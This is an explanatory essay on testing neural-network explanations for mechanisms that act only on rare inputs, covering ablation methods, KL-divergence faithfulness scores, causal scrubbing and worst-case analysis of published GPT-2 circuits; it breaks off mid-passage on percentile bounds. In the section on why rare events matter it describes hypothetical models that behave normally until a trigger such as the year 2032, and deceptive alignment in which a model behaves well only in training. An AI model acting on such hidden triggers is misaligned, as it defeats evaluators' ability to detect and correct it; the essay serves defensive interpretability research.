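# Testing explanations of neural networks for mechanisms that act only on rare inputs

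## Averaged faithfulness scores and mechanisms that rarely act

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers break the network into components and work out what each one does. They use this to form an explanation, which is a claim about which parts of the network produce a behaviour and how. To check an explanation, researchers usually run it beside the network on a sample of inputs, score how closely the two outputs match, and average the scores. A part of the network that acts on one input in a million, or only on inputs that an attacker picks, can have almost no effect on that average. Since 2024, several groups have worked on ways to detect such parts, estimate how often they act, or prove that they cannot do much harm.

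### From activations to token scores

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer in turn adds to this list. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while MLPs (small feed-forward networks) transform the numbers at a single position. The numbers the network computes for a given input are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

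After the last layer and a rescaling step, a linear map called the unembedding turns the final activations into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the small transformers studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the unembedding maps 512 activations to 48,262 logits. To get each token's probability, one raises e to the power of its logit and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other.

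### Circuits

In the indirect-object task, a model is given a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and has to predict the natural next word, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. The researchers made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average.

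Their explanation is a short algorithm carried out by particular heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and a last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output. Including supporting heads, the explanation involves 26 heads, which account for 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to perform a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines it more formally as a subgraph that connects input to output, in a graph of the network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry the output of one node into the input of another.

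Wang and colleagues also found components that act only under special conditions. When they removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads that do not normally move the name to the output took over the copying. The removal triggered these heads, rather than an unusual sentence, but the case shows that observing a network in ordinary operation can give a poor idea of what its parts can do.

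### Ablation

A circuit can't run by itself because its components need inputs from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Researchers therefore use ablation, which means running the whole network but replacing the outputs of everything outside the circuit. If the circuit does the task, the network's answer should stay the same. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. This is simple, but the component may never normally produce 0, and later components may depend on its usual output. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

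Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name repeats.

Resample ablation uses the component's output on another sampled input, the donor input (papers also call it a corrupted or patch input). For the sentence about Mary and John, a donor might be "Anna and Paul went to the shop. Lucy gave a drink to". *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the procedure edge by edge. The method runs the network on the donor, keeps each component's output, and then runs the network on the original sentence. Wherever the circuit lacks the edge from component X to component Y, the method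 subtracts X's ordinary output from Y's input and adds X's output on the donor. This works because components add their outputs into the residual stream. One component can therefore send its ordinary output to some later components and its donor output to others.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared how seven earlier works measured circuit faithfulness, found that no two used the same procedure, and showed that seemingly minor changes to the procedure can change a circuit's score a great deal. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. A score is therefore hard to interpret if the ablation method isn't reported.

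### KL divergence and the faithfulness score

To compare the circuit's output with the network's, one can look at the logit gap between two names, as Wang and colleagues did, or at the whole probability distribution over next tokens. The usual measure for the latter is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the network assigns probability P(i) to token i and the circuit assigns Q(i), then

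KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

with the sum over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly, never negative, and without an upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two continuations are possible, "Mary" and "John". The network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. Swapping the network and the circuit gives 0.31, so the order matters, and the network always comes first here. If the network is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 10 nats means that the circuit gives that token a probability of e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000.

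A faithfulness score turns such comparisons into one number. Shi and colleagues define it as an expectation: choose a measure of the difference d(x) between network and circuit on a single input x, then average it over the input distribution D, meaning the stated probabilities with which inputs are drawn:

faithfulness score = E over x from D of d(x).

With resample ablation, the average also runs over the donor inputs. Researchers can't compute the expectation exactly for any but very short text, so they report the mean over a sample. Under this convention a lower score means a more faithful circuit, though many papers report the percentage of performance recovered, where higher is better.

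Wang and colleagues computed their score by averaging the logit gap separately for the full network and for the circuit, then subtracting. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the network's 3.56. Errors can cancel under this method, so a circuit whose logit gap was 2 too high on half the inputs and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect score. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way, but averaging it still dilutes a large error on a few inputs with small errors on the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that aggregate faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes circuits that are faithful across a population of inputs even though their error varies widely between individual inputs. Some of that variation may come from the scoring formula, which divides by a quantity that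 is extremely small for certain inputs.

### A component that acts on one input in a million

A rare-input mechanism is a part of a network's computation that affects the output only on inputs of very low probability. In an invented example, a circuit accounts well for a network that does the indirect-object task, but the network has one more component outside the circuit, called the gated component. It outputs nothing except on one input in 1,000,000, where it writes a large vector into the residual stream and the network answers "John" instead of "Mary". On that input, it raises the KL divergence between the network and the circuit by 10 nats.

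On an ordinary input, none of the three ablations has any real effect on the gated component. Its output is already zero, so zero ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation changes almost nothing, because the component's mean output is a millionth of what it writes when it acts. Swapping in its output from a random donor input rarely changes anything, because the donor will almost never activate the component. On the one input in a million that does activate it, ablation deletes the vector it writes, and the circuit answers "Mary" where the network answers "John". Ablation can therefore expose the gated component, but only if someone runs it on such an input.

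Nobody knows how common components that rarely act are in real networks. After examining inputs on which the published indirect-object circuit performs badly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesized that parts of GPT-2 small outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active for certain objects. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

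A probability such as "one in a million" is meaningful only for a stated input distribution. The indirect-object dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has only eight possible objects for John to give. If the gated component responded only to a ninth object, its probability of activating on that dataset would be zero, and drawing more samples would not trigger it.

### Why so rare an event matters

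The plainest reason is the number of queries. A billion queries a day would set off the gated component about 1,000 times a day, and real services already handle more than a billion. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The journalist Kantrowitz later reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *OpenAI*, up from the 700 million that Chatterji and colleagues give for July 2025.

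Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, far fewer than a model receives in deployment, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes two ways a test can miss a failure. The queries in deployment may differ in kind from those in the test. Even when both come from the same distribution, deployment involves so many more queries that it includes events the test never sampled.

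Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do similar arithmetic for a smaller service. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, give an average of one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days will have none and others several. They also measured how much a small test can miss. When they took a single answer to each of 313 harmful requests, choosing the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. Their experiment concerns rare answers to a fixed request, whereas the gated component acts on rare inputs, but high volume makes both more likely to appear.

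Inputs that are very rare in training can also become much more likely when the distribution shifts, as Wu and Hilton point out. Text dated 2032 would be scarce in any test run today but very common in 2032, so the mechanism in Hilton's imagined model would go from almost never acting to acting most of the time, with no change to its weights.

An adversary who knows which input triggers the gated component can trigger it with every query, even if it would otherwise act on only one input in a million. An adversary who doesn't know can search for such an input. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may put more resources into this search than the developers put into theirs. Another of the Center's posts, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adds deceptive alignment as a special case of a shift in inputs, in which a model looks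 for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. The trigger is then any clue that reveals deployment, and a test made of training-like inputs will leave it out.

How much a rare mechanism matters depends on what it does. Giving a thousand wrong names a day would hurt hardly anyone, but the Alignment Research Center is concerned with behaviour so harmful that a single occurrence would be unacceptable.

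### Three claims about an explanation

"The explanation is faithful" can mean at least three things, and they differ for the gated component. As before, d(x) is the KL divergence between the network and the explanation on input x.

| Claim | In symbols | If the explanation omits the gated component but is accurate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| It is right on average | E[d(x)] ≤ ε | True for quite small ε |
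| It is wrong with probability at most p | Pr[d(x) > τ] ≤ p, for a chosen tolerance τ | True for p = 1 in 1,000,000, false for any smaller p |
| It is right on every input | d(x) ≤ τ for every x in a stated domain | False |

A low average limits how often large errors can occur, because d(x) is never negative. By Markov's inequality, the probability that d(x) reaches 10 nats is at most the average divided by 10. This limit is loose, since an average of 0.1 nats would still allow an error of 10 nats on one input in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often as the gated component acts. A small probability of error guarantees a low average only if the size of the errors is bounded, and KL divergence has no upper bound of its own. Both claims, about the average and about the probability of error, are weaker than a proof that the explanation is right on every input in a domain, because they hold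 only for the distribution they were made for. Such a proof establishes both for any distribution over the domain, including one that an adversary chooses.

All three kinds appear in the literature, often under the same word. The scores of Wang and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues are averages. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a model's error rate as the probability, over the input distribution, that it picks the wrong candidate answer. It scores a circuit the same way but treats the model's choice as the correct answer, so the circuit's error rate is the probability that it disagrees with the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the network's at every point of a stated domain, such as small regions around a set of chosen inputs, while the parts outside the circuit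 are held at fixed values. This criterion covers infinitely many inputs but would miss a trigger outside all the regions.

The methods below are ordered by the claim they can support, starting with averages. The worst-scoring inputs in a sample and estimates of rare probabilities come next, and give evidence about how often an explanation is wrong. Proofs come last, and can limit either an average or every single input, depending on the proof. They include proofs by pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values make it perform worst.

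## Calculating whether an average could reveal a rare mechanism

### How far the average moves

Let m be the average score that the explanation would get if the gated component did not exist. The component acts with probability p and raises the score by d when it does, so the true average is

(1 − p) · m + p · (m + d) = m + p · d.

For the gated component, p is 1/1,000,000 and d is 10 nats, so the average moves by 0.00001 nats.

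Evaluators can only estimate the average, and the estimate varies from one sample to the next. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, equals s/√n for n independent scores, where s is the standard deviation of a single score. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the published indirect-object circuit, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.70 nats, so s = 1.7 is a realistic value. With a million independent scores, the standard error is 0.0017 nats, which is 170 times the shift.

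Researchers often treat two standard errors as the smallest difference that stands out from noise. For the shift to be that large, they would need

n = (2s / (p · d))² = (3.4 / 0.00001)² ≈ 116 billion samples.

With 116 billion samples, the expected shift only just reaches the threshold, so the measured average would fall short of it about half the time. Detecting the component in 95% of attempts takes about 384 billion samples. The formula also assumes that m is known, but it never is. An evaluator who measures 0.20001 nats can't tell whether m is 0.2 and a rare mechanism adds the rest, or m is 0.20001 and no such mechanism exists.

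Seeing the component act once takes far fewer inputs than detecting its effect on the average. The chance that n independent inputs all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, or 3 million if p is one in a million. The table compares the two sample sizes for components that add 10 nats when they act, with s fixed at 1.7.

| How often the component acts | Shift in the average (nats) | Samples for a shift of two standard errors | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it act |
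|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | about 1,200 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | about 116,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | about 11.6 million | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 116 billion | about 3 million |

When a component becomes ten times rarer, detecting its effect in the average takes a hundred times as many samples, while observing it once takes only ten times as many.

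An evaluator who saves only the average score will miss a rare mechanism even if the sample includes its trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one of a million sampled inputs, and that input's score is 10 nats too high, or nearly six standard deviations. The score would be hard to miss in a sorted list, but it raises the average by only 10/1,000,000 nats, which is too little to notice.

The average works better if the evaluator already suspects a particular component. The evaluator can then run every input twice, with the component intact and with it ablated, and average the difference in score. Most of the noise cancels because the two runs are otherwise identical. The difference is zero except on triggering inputs, so the standard error of its average is about d · √(p/n). The average shift reaches two standard errors at 4/p samples, or 4 million, which would probably include a triggering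 input anyway.

More careful statistics help with a different problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should report a faithfulness score with a confidence interval, and should state the distributions from which they drew both the inputs and the interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives the sample size needed to estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

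n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the score is 1 when the circuit and the network choose different names and 0 when they agree. At 95% confidence, estimating the average score to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 samples. The gated component changes the average by one millionth, and estimating it to within that margin takes about 1.8 trillion samples. Asiaee also offers intervals that adapt to the observed variance, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments, but a reduction of that size would still leave more than 60 billion. An explanation can therefore receive a valid certificate of 99% average fidelity while omitting the gated component.

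### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator checks n inputs individually and the component never acts. The probability p that it acts on a given input may still be above zero. The chance of it never acting on n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. If p were above about 3/n, the component would therefore have acted at least once at least 95% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on p.

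The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30. The approximation is already good at n = 30, where the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%.

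If a component doesn't activate on any of 1,000 inputs, the upper limit on its activation rate is 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the gated component's actual rate. With a million inputs, the limit falls to 3 in a million, which would still allow 3,000 activations a day on a service with a billion daily queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million inputs without an activation. The same number of inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one activation when the true rate is one in a million, because both results come from the same equation.

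Of the rule's several assumptions, independence is the easiest to break. In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 donor inputs to produce a million scores, but they warn that the pairs are not independent. For a component that responds to the original input, the test contains only 1,000 independent draws, so the upper limit after no hits is 0.3% rather than 0.0003%.

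The inputs must also come from the distribution the claim is about, and the evaluator must recognise every hit. A hit that adds 10 nats is easy to recognise, but one that adds 2 nats would look like ordinary variation between inputs, so a count of zero would be very weak evidence that such hits are rare. The rule limits only how often hits occur, so a rare hit could still be arbitrarily bad.

### Ablating a component that is silent

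On ordinary inputs, the gated component outputs 0, and zero, mean and resample ablation all replace that output with 0 or very nearly 0. If the component writes the vector v when it acts, mean ablation in theory substitutes v/1,000,000. In practice it usually substitutes exactly 0, because researchers estimate the mean from a limited set of reference inputs, and a set of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger.

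The circuit's score is therefore the same, at least to many decimal places, with or without the component. Common methods for building circuits remove whatever barely affects the score, so they will tend to remove this component.

Resample ablation has one advantage over the other two, which is that every test draws two inputs. If an ordinary sentence meets a triggering donor, the ablation copies v into a run where the component would have stayed silent. The circuit may then answer "John" where the network answers "Mary". The chance that at least one of the two inputs is a trigger is 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2 in a million, so 1.5 million independent pairs give a 95% chance of a sighting. If a triggering donor also costs 10 nats, the shift in the average doubles, and the sample that the average needs falls to a quarter, about 29 billion. (If both inputs are triggers, the ablation swaps v for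 v and hides the component, but this happens once in a trillion pairs.)

This doubling requires donors from the same distribution as the inputs. Wang and colleagues used reference sentences with three unrelated names, so a component that needs a repeated name would never act on them. The vector must also have an effect when moved to another input. If v encodes "answer John" and the sentence is about Anna and Paul, the damage may be much smaller.

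uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found something resembling this route in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same donor, a function definition with a parameter named "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" as the next parameter, although the word did not occur in the original input. They took this as a sign that components outside the circuit have a strong influence and perhaps activate only on certain inputs. Their crossed design makes such a donor conspicuous, because it meets all 1,000 inputs and can spoil 1,000 scores.

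### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests which components matter. Many explanations also include claims about what each component represents. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method that tests both kinds of claim together. It measures the network's performance by its loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the outputs are. The method has four steps.

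1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. In one example, the network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A records whether the first number is above 3, part B records the same for the second, and part D records whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number play no role.
2. The researcher works out which activations should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should do as well as its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input.
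3. Starting at the output and moving back towards the input, an algorithm makes all of these swaps in a single run. For a part that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the recorded feature, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from any random input, with one such input shared by all those that feed the same node.
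4. The algorithm computes the loss of this patchwork run, repeats the procedure for many inputs, and averages. If the hypothesis is right, the result should match the network's ordinary average loss.

Redwood Research reports the match as a percentage, where 100% is the network's ordinary loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial hypotheses about its mechanism scored 88% and 84%, and a hypothesis that combined them scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. The combined hypothesis drew on up to 51 different inputs in one run.

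This does not reduce the number of inputs needed to observe the gated component acting. A hypothesis that omits the component treats it as irrelevant, so the component's output in each run comes from random inputs, any of which could be the trigger. With 51 such inputs per run, about 59,000 runs would give a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. But each run needs activations from all 51 inputs, so the total is still about 3 million inputs. It would be higher in practice, because some of the 51 cannot pass on the gated component's output.

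Redwood Research states that causal scrubbing may fail to reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way. One reason is that its tests use only inputs from the supplied dataset. If none of those inputs triggers the gated component, no permitted swap can involve v, and the incomplete hypothesis passes.

The other reasons apply even with ample data. A network may have a shortcut that works on some inputs, and other parts that suppress the shortcut where it would fail. On a dataset where the shortcut always works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. A hypothesis that omits them therefore makes the shortcut look more effective than it is, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits a part that helps.

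A score well below 100% is also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, admitted in a later comment under the post that he no longer knew what the percentages meant. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks various minor factors, or that it is basically wrong. Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing adversarial inputs. An explanation that omits the gated component would fare differently under that standard, since it would not help anyone find the component's trigger.

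Few researchers have adopted the stricter test. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, drew heavily on causal scrubbing but validated their circuits with mean ablation, a check that a silent component passes. They report that the circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards, and that in early results even one of its two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

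### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing compares two average losses, which can be equal even when the losses on individual inputs differ. Suppose a network receives four numbers and should return their sum. The first three are digits, and the fourth is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network returns the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2.

A researcher incorrectly proposes that the network ignores the last number. If the network did ignore it, swapping in the last number from any other input would not change the result, so causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a randomly chosen input.

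For the input (3, 8, 5, 1) the right answer is 17 and the network returns 19. If the replacement is −1, it returns 17, and the swap has removed the error. For (3, 8, 5, −1) the right answer is 15 and the network returns 17. If the replacement is 1, it returns 19, and the error grows to 4. Each of these cases makes up a quarter of all runs. In the other half, the replacement equals the original number and the error stays at 2. The average is

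¼ · 0 + ¼ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 2,

which is exactly the network's own average error. The false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, although half of the swaps changed the network's output.

This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, because a swap could only increase the error of a network that was always right. Cancellation also involves common events, half the inputs in the example, so more samples would only make the misleading result more precise. The gated component's error, by contrast, is always in the same direction but occurs too rarely to be detected in the average.

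### Per-input losses and adversarially chosen swaps

The simplest way to keep positive and negative changes from cancelling is to compare the losses on each input and average the absolute differences. In the summing network, the swaps change the error by −2 in a quarter of runs, by +2 in another quarter and by 0 in the rest, so the average change is 0 but the average absolute change is 1. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines its main score this way and calls it the average unexplained effect.

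They also describe a case where cancellation is useful. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores facts about animals, and asks it which of two animals is bigger. The model's answer will depend partly on how common each animal's name is in text. If the dataset also includes questions about which animal is smaller, this effect cancels in a difference of averages and the factual part remains. If the researcher compared results input by input, the explanation would also have to cover the name effect.

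Taking absolute values doesn't make a rare effect larger. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the unexplained effect can be very large on some inputs while its average stays small, and they suggest using the maximum where rare failures matter. But the maximum covers only inputs in the sample. One of their experiments used 100,000 passages of web text. If the gated component acted on one passage in a million, a sample of that size would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one such passage.

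Scores on individual inputs can also raise false alarms, because some formulas divide by the network's own effect on the input, which can be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes a sentence on which unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 to about 80 as the circuit got larger. Across inputs, the highest ratios tended to occur where the network's own effect was nearly zero, and the raw gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller there. To look for rare mechanisms, it is therefore better to sort inputs by a difference that isn't divided by the network's effect, such as KL divergence.

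Another option is to average separately over groups of inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* does this for inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. On the indirect-object task under mean ablation, the tested circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes. In one held-out set, GPT-2 small made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts, and the published circuit reproduced 14% of them. Because mistakes are under 1% of prompts, missing most of them lowers overall agreement by less than one percentage point. With 63 omitted combinations of a head and a token position restored, the circuit reproduced 75% of the mistakes and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on correct answers.

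These mistakes are thousands of times as common as the gated component's trigger, so finding them took no special search. But the same split would save work on rarer cases. The gated component makes the network give the wrong name, so an evaluator could run the network alone on 3 million inputs, then run the circuit only on the roughly 26,000 that the network gets wrong. This would miss a mechanism whose effect doesn't count as a mistake on the task.

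A tester can also choose swaps adversarially instead of at random. In the simplest version, an adversary picks the most damaging swap that the hypothesis permits. For the summing network, the adversary would replace −1 with 1 and leave every other input unchanged. Half the errors would then be 4 and half would be 2, and the average of 3 would expose the false hypothesis. Redwood Research proposes a related process in which an adversary adds detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed behaviour most. For example, restoring the link between the last number and the rest of the input would show that the link matters.

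An adversary who chooses the donors can magnify a rare mechanism's effect on the average if the pool contains even one donor that triggers it, because the adversary can use that donor on every input. If v has its full effect each time, the average rises by 10 nats instead of 0.00001. But a pool of 1,000 donors has only a 0.1% chance of containing a trigger, and a 95% chance again requires about 3 million donors.

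Per-input losses and adversarially chosen swaps therefore cannot reveal a mechanism that is absent from every sampled input and donor. Asiaee allows sampling to shift towards interventions that have already caused failures, with a reweighting that keeps the average valid, but this only helps after a first failure has been found. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires its "patching-robust" circuits to match the network for every replacement value that could arise anywhere in a continuous region of inputs. The trigger must lie within that region, but it need not have been sampled. The guarantee applies to a finite set of original inputs.

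## Examining the worst-scoring inputs instead of the average

An evaluator who keeps every input's score can read the worst-scoring ones, where a rare mechanism may stand out if the sample includes its trigger. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tried this on three published circuits. Studies from 2026 support part of this early result and complicate the rest.

### Sorting a million scores

Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One performs the indirect-object task, and the other performs the greater-than task, in which the model continues a text such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and any two digits above 94 are correct. The third circuit is in a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. It performs the docstring task, in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next parameter that hasn't been described.

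For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 donors, which gave a million KL divergences. They reported the mean, high percentiles and the maximum. For the ten worst pairs, they also listed the network's and the circuit's three most probable next tokens, so that readers could see what went wrong.

| Circuit | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
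|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |

The worst score is about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean for the first two circuits and 3.1 for the third. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the first two tails are somewhat heavier than normal and the third is lighter. The means are also high, so the circuits do badly on ordinary pairs as well as rare ones in this test. If the network is almost certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 nats means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 170. The choice of donors explains much of this poor performance on ordinary pairs.

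If one of the 1,000 inputs triggered the gated component, more than half of that input's pairs would probably score above 14.64. But the sample has only a 0.1% chance of containing such an input.

### What the worst pairs have in common

In the worst pair for the indirect-object circuit, the input was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The donor input was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and its object was a drink. The network answered "Tiffany", but the circuit's first choice was "them", as it was in eight of the ten worst pairs. The object was a kiss in four of the ten inputs, a basketball in four and a necklace in two. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. When they grouped all the scores by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly in the top percentiles, but so did some other objects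 and some combinations of object and place.

Ten pairs are weak evidence for a pattern. These ten contain only six different inputs, and all four mentions of a kiss come from one sentence about Erica and Justin. Another pattern fits the list even better, since in every pair the right answer is a woman's name and the donor contains only men's names. A list of worst cases can suggest hypotheses like these, but deciding between them requires a separate experiment.

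There is reason for some caution about the scores, because two of the ten seem inconsistent with the printed outputs. In these two pairs, the circuit's first choice is the same name as the network's, yet the divergences are 13.50 and 13.35 nats. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's most probable token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257, and a name ranked first can contribute at most 10.8 nats. The other tokens are very unlikely to contribute the rest, because the network gives them little probability. Either the scores cover more than the final token or the printed outputs come from a different calculation.

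The docstring failures have a clearer source, since seven of the ten worst pairs use the same donor, which has a parameter called "file". The authors could not confirm any pattern in the inputs that scored badly.

The greater-than failures can be predicted without assuming that the circuit lacks a mechanism. Eight of the ten worst pairs use the input about 1694, which allows only the endings 95 to 99. The donors' years end in 01, which allows 02 to 99. If the network spread its probability evenly over its 5 endings, and the circuit over the donor's 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats. The divergence is smaller for inputs with earlier years, which allow more endings. In all ten pairs, the circuit's first choice matched the network's. An input with a high score is therefore worth examining, but simple arithmetic may explain the score without a missing mechanism.

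### Whether freely mixed donors are a fair test

Researchers originally found and tested these circuits with donors that resembled the input. For the indirect-object task, the donor had the same place and object and differed only in the names. With freely mixed donors, ablation also replaces whatever the rest of the network computes about places and objects. One can object that the circuit was never supposed to work under these conditions, so its failures are weak evidence against the original claim.

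uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that no step in the published explanation depends on the place or the object, so replacing that information should do no harm. They add that the task doesn't require this information, and that the mixed inputs still follow the same narrow template. The reply is convincing as far as the choice of name goes. It is weaker for KL divergence, which also registers small shifts among words such as "the" and "her" that may well depend on the object.

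They also repeated the test with a million independently sampled pairs whose donors matched the input as in the original datasets. The mean for the indirect-object circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59 nats, and the maximum fell from 14.64 to 8.83. The new mean and maximum were 1.38 and 9.97 for the docstring circuit, and 0.08 and 0.60 for greater-than. The donors' places and objects had thus caused most of the average error on the indirect-object task, but the worst cases were now 15.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.6. These cases were also clearer mistakes. In all ten bad pairs listed for this task, the circuit predicted the repeated name, for example "Jacob" where the network correctly predicted "Stephen".

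The object is again a kiss or a necklace in seven of the ten inputs. But all ten also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", whereas every input in the earlier list has "went to the". This difference may matter, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different wordings of the same task. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the circuits for two groups of wordings shared almost no edges. A circuit that fits most wordings could therefore fail on another, whatever the object.

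Even with a matched donor, ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They paired circuits of equal size and checked which circuit in each pair had the better average KL divergence on 100 prompts, and which agreed more often with the network's answers on 100 others. Among circuits produced by four automated methods for four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better average agreed with the network less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When they restored selected signals from the intact network, 96 of 100 chosen reversals of this kind disappeared.

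Some of these reversals are probably noise, since 100 prompts are few, and some arise because making distributions close is a different goal from making answers agree. The experiment still suggests checking any list of worst pairs by rerunning each bad input with many donors. A failure that persists across donors probably comes from the input, as it would for the gated component's trigger, while one that disappears came from the original donor.

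### Bounding a percentile

A percentile from a sample can be too low by chance. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how large a sample has to be for a reliable upper bound on the true percentile. Let p be the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.999 for the score that one input in 1,000 exceeds. The evaluator sorts n independent scores from low to high, adds a safety margin ε, and reports the score at rank

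k = (p + ε) · n, rounded up.

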